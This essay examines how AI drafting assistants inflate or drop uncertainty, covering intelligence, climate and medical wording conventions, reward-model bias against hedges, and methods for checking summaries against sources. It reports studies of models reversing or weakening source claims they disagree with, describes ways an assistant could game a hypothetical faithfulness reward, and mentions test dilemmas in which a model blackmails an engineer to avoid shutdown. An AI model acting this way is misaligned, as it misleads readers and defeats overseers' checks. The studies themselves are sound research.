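Both ODNI and the IPCC separate confidence from likelihood. ODNI's rule against putting the two in one sentence is easy to follow in a memo: "The expansion will likely save more than it costs. I have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one site." ODNI also asks analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and, where appropriate, to identify what would change their judgment. Here, the manager is assuming tenants elsewhere will respond as those at Mill Lane did. The committee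 should reconsider if arrears don't fall at the first few new sites.

The IPCC's confidence scale runs from very low to very high. The rating depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They prefer a numerical range to a word when there is enough information, and they allow plain statements of fact when the evidence is overwhelming. Authors must also provide a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence. In a one-page memo, it may be enough to make clear that the 60 percent is the manager's own estimate.

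Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy they suggest is having each person write down an estimate before the discussion. The manager could ask three colleagues to do this. If their estimates ranged from 25 to 70 percent, the committee would need to know that range, because the lowest estimate is below the break-even point.

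A housing office probably shouldn't copy the whole IPCC system. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. If trained scientists have trouble telling the scales apart, a committee reading a single page will too.

### Wording for strong and weak evidence

GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, has four levels of certainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, recommend wording for each level that also reflects the size of the effect. If early calls had a moderate effect, the wording would be:

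| Certainty of the evidence | Recommended wording |
|---|---|
| High | Early calls reduce arrears. |
| Moderate | Early calls probably reduce arrears. |
| Low | Early calls may reduce arrears. |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of early calls on arrears. |

Writers add "slightly" when an effect is small but important. They can also replace "probably" with "likely", which gives "likely" another official meaning, this time without a percentage.

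One example in the guidance closely resembles Mill Lane. A treatment is estimated to raise quality of life by 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, with an interval from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 4.2. The smallest change that matters is 1 point, and the certainty is low. Santesso and colleagues would write that the treatment "may increase quality of life", rather than that it has no effect, because the best estimate is an important improvement. The wide interval is one reason the certainty is low. A memo stating that early calls made no difference would similarly misreport the pilot, even though the pilot's interval includes zero.

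Santesso and colleagues point out that the interval also leaves out doubts about bias in a study and about how well the results apply elsewhere. A small pilot without a comparison group would probably rate as low certainty at best, so the GRADE sentence would be "Early calls may reduce arrears." Under the guidance, writers can also give the estimate, its interval and the level of certainty separately. The firm memo similarly gives the figures and the reasons for doubt, which are more useful to the committee than "may".

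Santesso and colleagues surveyed 91 people, mostly specialists in reviewing evidence, and some objected that "may" could equally mean "may not". But at least half rejected each of the alternatives "appears", "suggests" and "likely" for weak evidence, though the researchers kept "suggests" as an option. They also warned that applying the wording automatically can produce "a list of monotonous statements". An assistant that put "may" in every sentence would write something close to the overcautious memo.

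Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research, uses GRADE's wording. In its guide for authors, *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) calls for conclusions that are "as practical and unambiguous as possible" and tells authors to avoid "More research is needed", because it is of little use to people making decisions. Where a GRADE rating is available, it should accompany the result everywhere the result appears, and every summary should have the same caveats as the full text. The housing memo's subject line could therefore be "Recommendation: extend early calls to all sites", which needs no hedge, but not "Early calls cut arrears by 12 percent", which would bring back the overstated claim.

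GRADE also limits how firm a recommendation can be. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty and make conditional ones when certainty is low. A 2026 guideline on lung transplants, *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. Almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation, but a substantial number would decline a conditional one.

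By that standard, the manager's recommendation is conditional, because a committee that couldn't afford to lose £100,000 could sensibly say no. The manager can still write "I recommend", since the committee will take the phrase in its ordinary sense and can see the risk in the same paragraph. It would be too strong to write "The committee has no realistic alternative".

Guideline panels sometimes make an exception and issue a strong recommendation on weak evidence. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* collects reasons for doing so. One is that people already use something widely without harm. The World Health Organization relied on this reason when it recommended making folic acid supplements available for people planning a pregnancy to manage on their own. This reasoning would be less persuasive for early calls, which have had one short trial and would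 cost £100,000.

### How readers interpret "likely"

Official definitions help only if readers know them. An older CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found reasonable agreement about "likely" and "probable", but none about "possible" or many verb forms. Members of the public vary more. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training interpret such words. The average interpretation of "common" ranged from 34 to 71 percent across studies. People took "rare" to mean about 10 percent on average. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels define it as at most 0.1 percent, so a patient could overestimate the risk of a side effect a hundredfold.

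Adding numbers to probability words helps, but their position matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Some saw only the words, while others saw ODNI's percentages in brackets after each term. The rest could open a table of the percentages or hover over a term to see them.

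The researchers measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If someone answered 1–15 percent for "very unlikely", which ODNI defines as 5–20 percent, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent with numbers in brackets. The table and the hovering text made little difference. Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with IPCC sentences, in which people opened the table only one time in eight.

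People who saw the brackets could copy the numbers, so the experiment may exaggerate how much better they understood the sentences. But a committee member who can repeat the right range has the information the decision requires. The result suggests that an assistant shouldn't move the figures to an appendix to make the page look cleaner.

In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words, yet writers often avoid numbers because they think readers dislike them. Writers also avoid numbers because they seem too precise. This is a more serious worry, since the manager couldn't justify choosing 60 percent over 55. But writing "likely" would only hide the guess. With "about 60 percent," the committee can compare the estimate with the break-even point of 33 percent and see that a small error wouldn't change the decision.

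Assistants can also choose the wrong word for a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven terms for the likelihood and one of seven for the uncertainty. A model scored 1 if its terms always followed the order of the underlying numbers and it used the full set. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for uncertainty. Most chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were.

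A different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, so the exact figures depend on the method. Most of the other models were small, and newer ones may do better. But giving the models summary figures instead of raw values didn't help, which suggests that their main difficulty was choosing the words. An assistant that copies the interval from the manager's notes doesn't have to choose them.

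### A drafting procedure

These conventions and experiments suggest five steps for an assistant to take before it polishes the prose:

1. List the document's main claims, separating what happened from what caused it, what will happen next and what the reader should do.
2. Beside each claim, write what supports it and who said it. The labelled fields that helped doubts survive in stored notes would work here too.
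3. Cut every hedge that doesn't reflect a gap or doubt in that list.
4. State each real doubt once, next to the claim it affects, if it could change the decision.
5. Keep disagreements, including who disagrees and why.

For the housing memo, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Support in the notes | Treatment in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears at Mill Lane fell by 12 percent | Figures for 84 tenants, with a wide interval | State it with the range |
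| The calls caused the fall | No comparison, and the rent accounts team has another explanation | Don't claim it, and give the other explanation |
| The calls will work elsewhere | The manager's estimate of 60 percent | Present it as the manager's judgment |
| The expansion will save £300,000 | An estimate that assumes the calls work | Keep the condition |
| The office should expand | The calculation of costs and savings | State it without a hedge |

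The overcautious version may have come from treating all five claims as equally doubtful. In the overstated version, the assistant wrote about the cause and the saving as firmly as about the recommendation. Separating the claims lets the assistant be firm about the recommendation without changing the others.

Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017), a group that reviews research on kidney disease, calls a difference substantial if it might affect a decision. The break-even point provides a numerical threshold for that test. The committee needs to know that the benefit increase might explain the whole fall, because the chance of success could then drop below one in three. The assistant could leave out a correction that changed the fall from 12 to 11.8 percent.

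A document that includes dissent should also include the reason for it. "Some colleagues have raised concerns" records the disagreement, but from that sentence the committee couldn't tell that the concerns came from the people who handle the rent accounts, and wouldn't know to ask them about April. "The rent accounts team thinks April's benefit increase explains part of the fall" is only a few words longer and gives the committee a claim it can check.

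Nobody appears to have tested this exact procedure. It resembles the combination of full sources and claim-by-claim checking that reduced smoothing the most in research reports, so it will probably reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### The note to the manager

The assistant can send the finished memo with a short message:

> I've opened with a firm recommendation and cut the general cautions. I kept the range around the 12 percent, the rent accounts team's explanation and the lack of a comparison, because they could change the committee's decision. The memo presents the 60 percent as your estimate. If you have arrears figures from other sites for January to June, I can use them to update the finding. If the office could stop the expansion early, I'd also suggest adding a review date.

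The message mentions only the doubts that matter to the decision and does not list every deleted "potentially". The assistant keeps the review date as a suggestion because nothing in the notes indicates that the office could stop early. Whether the manager may overrule the remaining caveats depends on the kind of document and what is at stake.

More figures could either strengthen or weaken the memo. If arrears at the other sites stayed flat from January to June, the benefit increase would be a less likely explanation, and the manager could make a stronger case for the calls. If arrears also fell by 12 percent at those sites, without any calls, the manager would have little reason to recommend the expansion.

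## How training produces the problem and how it could correct it

Few employees will write out a five-step drafting procedure every time they want a memo. If assistants are to preserve uncertainty without being reminded, they have to learn to do so in training. But some of the training that makes them pleasant to use may teach them the opposite.

### From raw text to an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, a base model, can continue almost any document, but if someone asks it for a memo, it may just produce more requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically in stages:

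- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies.
- In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of reply that raters chose over another.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earns a reward for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

Preference training is the likeliest source of trouble for memos. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. A common formula converts the scores of replies A and B into the chance that a rater would choose A:

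P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores one point more than B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 73 percent. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

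Suppose a rater compares two versions of the Ashby memo, one with "may have reduced" and one with "reduces". A rater who checks both against the notes should choose "may have reduced", but one with forty more pairs to judge might not open the notes and might choose "reduces" because it reads better. The training data would record that choice but not the reason for it, so the assistant would learn to write "reduces".

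### Raters who mark down doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this kind of bias in four public preference datasets and in a reward model trained on them. They gave the reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". In the datasets, they counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the texts that raters had chosen and in those they had rejected.

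| Wording | Reward model's average score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's") | 4.03 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Certain ("I'm 100% certain it's") | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubtful ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters didn't favour expressions of certainty either, which were slightly more common in rejected texts. In paired comparisons, they chose texts that expressed doubt 9 percent less often than plain ones. This fits how assistants edit notes, deleting "may have" far more readily than they add "definitely". But readers still take plain wording as confident. In the same study, people relied on plain answers nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

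The reward model also seems to have exaggerated the raters' bias. The usual formula converts a gap of 5.89 points between plain and doubtful wording into a 99.7 percent chance that a rater would choose the plain wording, and the raters were far less consistent than that. However, the test used fragments of replies, and a reward model trained on complete replies may score fragments oddly.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from successive stages of training. Early GPT-3 models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, but this reversed after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between the base models and the finished assistants. All these models are now obsolete. The preference data also can't establish that raters disliked doubt itself, because people and models often hedge when they don't know the answer, and some of the rejected texts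 may have been worse for that reason.

A later experiment avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing only the hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. A wrong answer is less harmful with a hedge, so a reward model should score the hedged version higher, but all five tended to score it lower. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

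Fein and colleagues partly corrected this bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each reply internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for hedged answers and for direct ones separately, treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed each list's component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The bias shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent.

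This correction would remove an unfair penalty from the faithful Ashby memo, but it would also remove the penalty from a memo that invented a doubt. To tell the two apart, a reward model has to compare each memo with the notes, and neither study tested that comparison. One of the four collections that Zhou and colleagues examined contains summaries, but the published figures combine it with the others. A direct test would give reward models a set of notes and two memos that were identical except that only one included "may have". Preference training is an established source of bias in question answering, but until someone runs this test, it is only a plausible cause of inflation in rewrites.

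### Habits learned from press releases and news

Some of the overstatement may begin before post-training. The text that models learn from includes press releases and news reports, which often present tentative findings as discoveries, and models may have learned to do the same.

Belem and colleagues found higher distortion in news rewriting, and extra inflation when models always picked the most likely next word. Both results offer some indirect support for the idea that firm phrasing is part of the genre. But the older GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models were also trained on plenty of news, and they hedged more than the finished assistants did.

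Pre-training could supply the confident phrases, and preference training could then make them more frequent. Researchers could separate the two effects by having a base model and its later versions rewrite the same sentences. This is feasible because some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, and a recent study has already used such versions to investigate a different kind of unfaithful summary.

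### When the model disagrees with the source

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* tests whether a model reports a document accurately when it disagrees with it. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words and presented as the findings of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except for the central claim. One might report that a study confirmed a vaccine's safety, for example, and the other that it confirmed the vaccine was dangerous. The measure is

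gap = faithful summaries of claims the model accepts (%) − faithful summaries of claims it rejects (%).

A summary could fail by weakening "confirmed" to "claims", adding a word such as "debunked", inserting a correction, or treating the document as fiction. A model could also fail by refusing the task or reversing the document's claims. A faithful summary with a separate disclaimer counted as a success, so models could still disagree openly.

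The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points across 22 models and intermediate versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It faithfully summarised about 99 percent of the claims it accepted but only 66.7 percent of those it rejected. Larger models usually had larger gaps than smaller models in the same family, perhaps because they have firmer beliefs and detect more reliably when a claim conflicts with them. The test did not include the newest models.

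For three publicly available models, the gap grew sharply during preference training.

| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The type of failure also changed. On safety-related topics, Tülu 3 70B reversed the source's claim in 6.2 percent of summaries before DPO and 46.9 percent afterwards, while weakened claims rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. A reader might notice a weakened claim from awkward wording such as "the authors allege", but nothing in a reversed claim shows that it was changed.

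The researchers suggest that raters had rejected faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that models learned from this to avoid passing such claims on. Their checks support only part of this explanation. Removing the safety material from training improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points because faithfulness got slightly worse on factual and mathematical topics. Tülu 3's reward model also scored the faithful summary higher in most pairs, though less often on safety topics (78.6 percent) than on matters of opinion (97.4 percent). The experiments also don't show that DPO itself causes the problem, since a model trained with another method might learn the same thing from the same choices.

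Belem and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between a model's agreement with a claim and how its rewrite changed the claim's certainty. Both results could be right. The sentences in Belem's study came from published research, which a model would seldom reject outright, whereas half of these documents made claims that the model had strong reason to think false. The gap was close to zero on historical, political and unsettled scientific questions, where models had no firm belief.

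A model has no firm belief about complaints at Ashby either, so it is more likely to inflate the callback memo's claims. If the council asks for a summary of residents' objections and one resident claims that phone masts cause cancer, the assistant may instead weaken or reverse the claim. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37.2 to 45.7 percent of the ordinary summaries were unfaithful. Most of these weakened the claim, and reversals almost disappeared, probably because the posts were less assertive than the invented studies. The study did not include accurate versions of the posts for comparison, so the models might have weakened some of the claims whatever they believed.

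### Why training a model to hedge more would fail

Assistants often strengthen claims, so a developer might train them to hedge more. Suppose this training lowers the expressed certainty of everything an assistant writes by 0.30.

| Source | c(source) | Rewrite before training | Rewrite after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Callbacks may have reduced complaints" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "Waits fell every month" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

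After training, the assistant distorts both sentences instead of one, even though the average δ improves from 0.25 to an almost perfect −0.05. The memo still presents the complaints as too certain, and it now casts doubt on a fall in waiting times that the council measured. GPT-6 Astra tends to soften claims under the threat of peer review, which shows that a current model can overcorrect in this way.

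Changing what the training rewards looks more promising. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a disputed source was always the chosen one, then repeated only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In a different model, the paper identified an internal direction that separated accepted from rejected claims, similar to the one Fein and colleagues had found for hedges. Removing it restored 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries, though the sample had only 30 documents.

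A developer could build similar pairs for memos by choosing the draft that is as tentative or firm as the notes. Nobody has shown that this would work for hedges, and half the gap remained in the published result.

### Teaching a model to express its own doubt

Other methods train models to express doubt accurately, but the doubt is usually the model's own. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, propose one called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It creates training examples in five steps:

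1. Take an answer that the model has given to a question.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Compare each claim with the model's other answers to the same question. The model's confidence is the share of those answers that don't contradict the claim.
4. Add a hedge that matches the confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "certain" for anything above 0.90.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

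The model then trains on the new answers, so it learns to hedge without answering every question many times. Nobody needs to know which answers are correct, because the method matches the wording to how consistently the model answers, not to whether the answers are true.

Eikema and colleagues used ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions. They scored the trained models from 0 to 1, where 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. When another model worked hedges naturally into the training answers, OLMo 2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. It scored almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy on the original set fell slightly, from 23.6 to 21.9 percent.

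If a model gives a different name each time someone asks who directed a film, its confidence in each name is very low, and the scale's terms for very low confidence are "impossible" and "almost impossible". More than half of the trained model's answers used one of these terms. In a memo, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" would read as a firm denial, when the model was only guessing.

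The method measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, so it could make the Ashby memo worse. Suppose an assistant drafts the memo ten times and drops "may have" each time, writing "Callbacks reduced complaints." None of the drafts contradicts another, so the model's confidence comes out as 1 and the matching hedge is "certain". The method would then teach the assistant to write that callbacks certainly reduced complaints.

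Faithful Uncertainty Tuning brings the wording closer to the model's confidence, whereas preserving the source means keeping δ at zero. A developer could perhaps adapt the method by replacing the third step, so that each claim's confidence came from the notes. This would require a reliable way to score the notes. Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested even the original method on summaries or other long texts.

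Fine-tuning can also improve other ways of expressing doubt in answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested did this poorly, but that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model made its hedges a better guide to whether it was right. The confidence behind a hedge can still depend on the task. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) calculated the average confidence behind each expression that 13 models used. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averages differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 within one kind of task and by 0.12 to 0.29 across different tasks. Even a model that had learned to use "likely" well in answers about film directors might use it differently in a briefing.

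### Confidence scores in a report-writing agent

A confidence score based on what an agent has read would be closer to what a briefing needs. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that produces such scores. One part of the system plans the sections of a report, another researches them, and a third completes the text. The research part alternates between thinking, searching and reading. After each round it estimates how well the evidence so far supports its current conclusion, so the score should fall when sources are thin or disagree.

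One published example concerns the principles of the investor Duan Yongping. The agent gave a confidence of 3 after its first search, then opened one of the results and raised the score to 8. As printed in the paper, the document contained only one sentence, which listed three principles and had already appeared in full in the search results. The score therefore rose five points without new evidence. It fell to 5 after another search.

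The researchers tested how well the agent's confidence scores matched its accuracy on difficult research questions. Its calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36 and GPT-4o's 0.39. They tested calibration on questions rather than full reports because a long report has no single correct answer to compare with. The quality of the full reports was modest, at 34.1 against 48.9 for the best system in the comparison. The researchers also claim that the method increases users' trust, but their experiments measured accuracy, calibration and report quality, not trust.

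In a briefing on callbacks, the director could use low scores to decide which claims to check. A score couldn't replace the explanation, because a 5 might mean that there was one weak study, or that a good study contradicted three weak ones. The director could do more with the fact that a comparison of 12 offices had found no effect than with any score.

### A reward for keeping the source's certainty

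A developer could also reward faithful drafts directly. The following reward is an invented illustration that nobody has tested:

R = Q − w₁I − w₂D.

Q is a score for writing quality. I is the average inflation across the memo's claims, and D is the average deflation, with unchanged claims counting as zero in both. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the penalty for each kind of distortion. Keeping I and D separate prevents an overstated claim from cancelling an understated one.

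Suppose the notes contain three claims: callbacks may have reduced complaints (0.40), waits perhaps fell too (0.50), and the trial ran for three months (0.90). With both weights set to 1, three drafts would score as follows.

| Draft | Certainty of the three claims | Q | I | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Overcautious | 0.30, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
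| Faithful | 0.40, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The overstated draft would score higher on quality alone. With the penalties, the faithful draft scores higher only if w₁ is more than a third. If w₁ were 0.2, the overstated draft would score 0.84, and training would teach the assistant to overstate.

Training tends to favor the easiest way to raise a reward, and this reward has several loopholes. An assistant could add nine undisputed facts, such as the office's address and opening hours, to the overstated draft. The same inflation would then average 0.075 over twelve claims, and if the padding didn't reduce Q, the draft would score 0.825 and beat the faithful one. The assistant could also leave out both tentative claims, so that it had nothing to distort, and a memo with a quality score of 0.85 would win. Or it could say in the opening line that callbacks reduced complaints and put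 "may have" in the last paragraph, where a judge might find it and count the claim as faithful.

A better version would add up the distortion instead of averaging it, count omitted doubts that could change the decision, and check every place a claim appears. It would also need to exempt recommendations, which can properly be firmer than anything in the notes. Each addition gives a model judge more to assess, and the assistant may learn to use whatever wording the judge misjudges.

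Unequal weights would cause a subtler problem. A developer might set w₁ to 3 and w₂ to 1 because inflation seems more dangerous in a medical record. Suppose the judge is equally likely to score the source's "may have" anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50. The assistant's safest wording would be at 0.40 with equal weights, but at 0.35 with weights of 3 and 1, because the penalty for overshooting is three times the penalty for undershooting. The assistant would learn to understate claims slightly whenever it couldn't predict the judge's score.

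Existing rewards for caution wouldn't solve the problem either. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when p is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). That threshold is 50 percent when λ is 1 and 99 percent when λ is 100. The rule is sensible for a medical question, but a model that was sure callbacks work would earn the full point for writing "reduces", even if the council's evidence was weak.

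*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes excess hedging to stop models from gaming the judge. Each hedge beyond a free allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39 percent. The allowance grows with the length of the description. For a memo, it would also have to depend on the notes, or an assistant that faithfully reported five real doubts would get the same penalty as one that added five hedges to raise its score.

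### Whether the habit would carry over

Even a good reward can cover only some of the documents people ask for. An assistant trained on council memos might still drop doubts from case summaries or its own stored notes. No study has examined this exact question, but research on other trained behaviour suggests what might help.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example replies also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

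In the most efficient training, which looked quite different from the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

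For drafting, this would suggest training an assistant to advise people as well as write for them. An employee might ask whether it is fair to leave finance's objection out of a memo, and the assistant would explain what the director needs to know and why. An assistant that learned the reason might also apply it to case summaries, even if its training included none. But the results may not transfer, because blackmail is rare and obviously wrong, while deleting "may" is a small stylistic habit that a model repeats in thousands of ordinary sentences.

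Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model about the size of o4-mini that was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well. The effect showed up on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but faded in conversations and agentic tasks. The documents were all fictional scenarios and the model had no other safety training, whereas Kutasov and colleagues combined several kinds of material. Seven months after the more hopeful results from Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), who works there, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

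The explanation given with the examples may also affect what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them in the ordinary way. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

Drafting examples have the same ambiguity. An assistant trained on a thousand memos that correctly keep "may have" could learn to match the source, or just that careful memos contain "may have". The training set would also need firm notes whose correct memo has no hedges, and sources the model believes are wrong but has to report as written.

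## How the behaviour can be checked

Developers and organisations can tell whether an assistant preserves uncertainty only by comparing its documents with their sources. The comparison has five steps, and each can fail without leaving any sign in the result.

| Step | For the Ashby memo | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split the document into claims | Separate "complaints fell" from "callbacks caused the fall" | A claim loses a qualifier that appears in the next clause |
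| Match each claim to its source | Find the line in the notes about complaints | A claim merged from several sources matches only the most favourable one |
| Compare certainty, scope and attribution | Notice the loss of "may have" and "at the Ashby office" | The checker confirms that the topic is the same and stops there |
| Look for omitted caveats | Notice that the memo never mentions finance's objection | Nothing in the memo prompts anyone to look |
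| Decide which changes matter | Treat the missing objection as serious and a missing form number as trivial | Reviewers disagree about what is serious |

### Splitting and matching claims

The parts of a sentence should be checked separately, because one can be right and another wrong. "Complaints fell by 15 percent and staff prefer the new system" combines a measured figure with one manager's opinion, so a single verdict would either accept the opinion or reject the figure. But splitting sentences too finely causes false alarms. If a memo reads, "Callbacks may explain the fall, although two staff joined at the same time," a checker that looks only at the first half will wrongly report that the memo left out the extra staff.

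*TriQua* (2026) reduces this problem by attaching qualifiers to each small fact, then asking a model whether the fact makes sense to someone who has read nothing else. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes restoring a claim's missing context to see whether the verdict changes. In one example, a claim about John's comments left out that he made them in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, and this omission changed the verdict the evidence supported. A checker could restore "at Ashby, from March to May" to a claim in the memo and see whether the notes then support it.

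Merged claims are harder to match because no single passage in the sources corresponds to them. A program that picks the most similar passage may find one that supports the claim and stop there. The checker has to search every source for contrary evidence, as SMOOTH-SCORE does with the documents a report cites.

### Finding what the document leaves out

Model judges are poor at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes built from consultation transcripts. The notes in each pair were identical except that one omitted, added or altered a fact. A judge with the transcript should have rated the flawed note lower. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

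Rewording the question or having the judge vote several times didn't solve the problem. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note, did help. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. A slower version with separate steps flagged 24.6 and 2.7 percent. Both versions still missed most omissions. They also failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another, which would be a problem for a memo that mentions the extra staff in an appendix but not beside the finding.

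A checker should list every doubt in the notes and look for each one in the memo, rather than ask whether the memo leaves anything out. The list should come from the notes, not from a document that a person wrote earlier, which may contain errors of its own. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In some, a remark such as "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

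Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. They replace one fact in it with a plausible alternative and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the summary:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

S is the summary, X the original source and X′ the altered one. ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the summary, given a source. If the tester changes "two extra staff" to "five extra staff", a summary that mentions two extra staff becomes less likely, so Δ is positive. The change hardly affects a summary that doesn't mention staff.

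The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries in which one kept a fact and the other omitted it. In 24 pairs, the fact was a qualification. With several replacements for each fact, the method ranked a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without 76 to 83 percent of the time. The best method that used only the text did so 64 percent of the time. But when the researchers corrected for harmless rewording in the source, a version with one replacement per fact scored only 59 to 62 percent, so the signal depends partly on wording. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can't replace the list of doubts.

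A program could learn what belongs on that list from past documents. *OmitEHR* (2026) learns from clinicians' old summaries which sentences in a medical record they tend to include, then flags similar sentences that an AI summary leaves out. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary with this method, compared with 3.3 with a pipeline built on language models. Using the same method for memos carries a risk, because if an organisation's past memos routinely left out dissent, the program would learn to treat dissent as unimportant.

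### Counting hedges and scoring certainty

The easiest check is to count hedge words. *Style over Substance?* (2026) uses this method sensibly, counting hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim) per 1,000 words to confirm that its confident and tentative versions of the same scientific papers differed.

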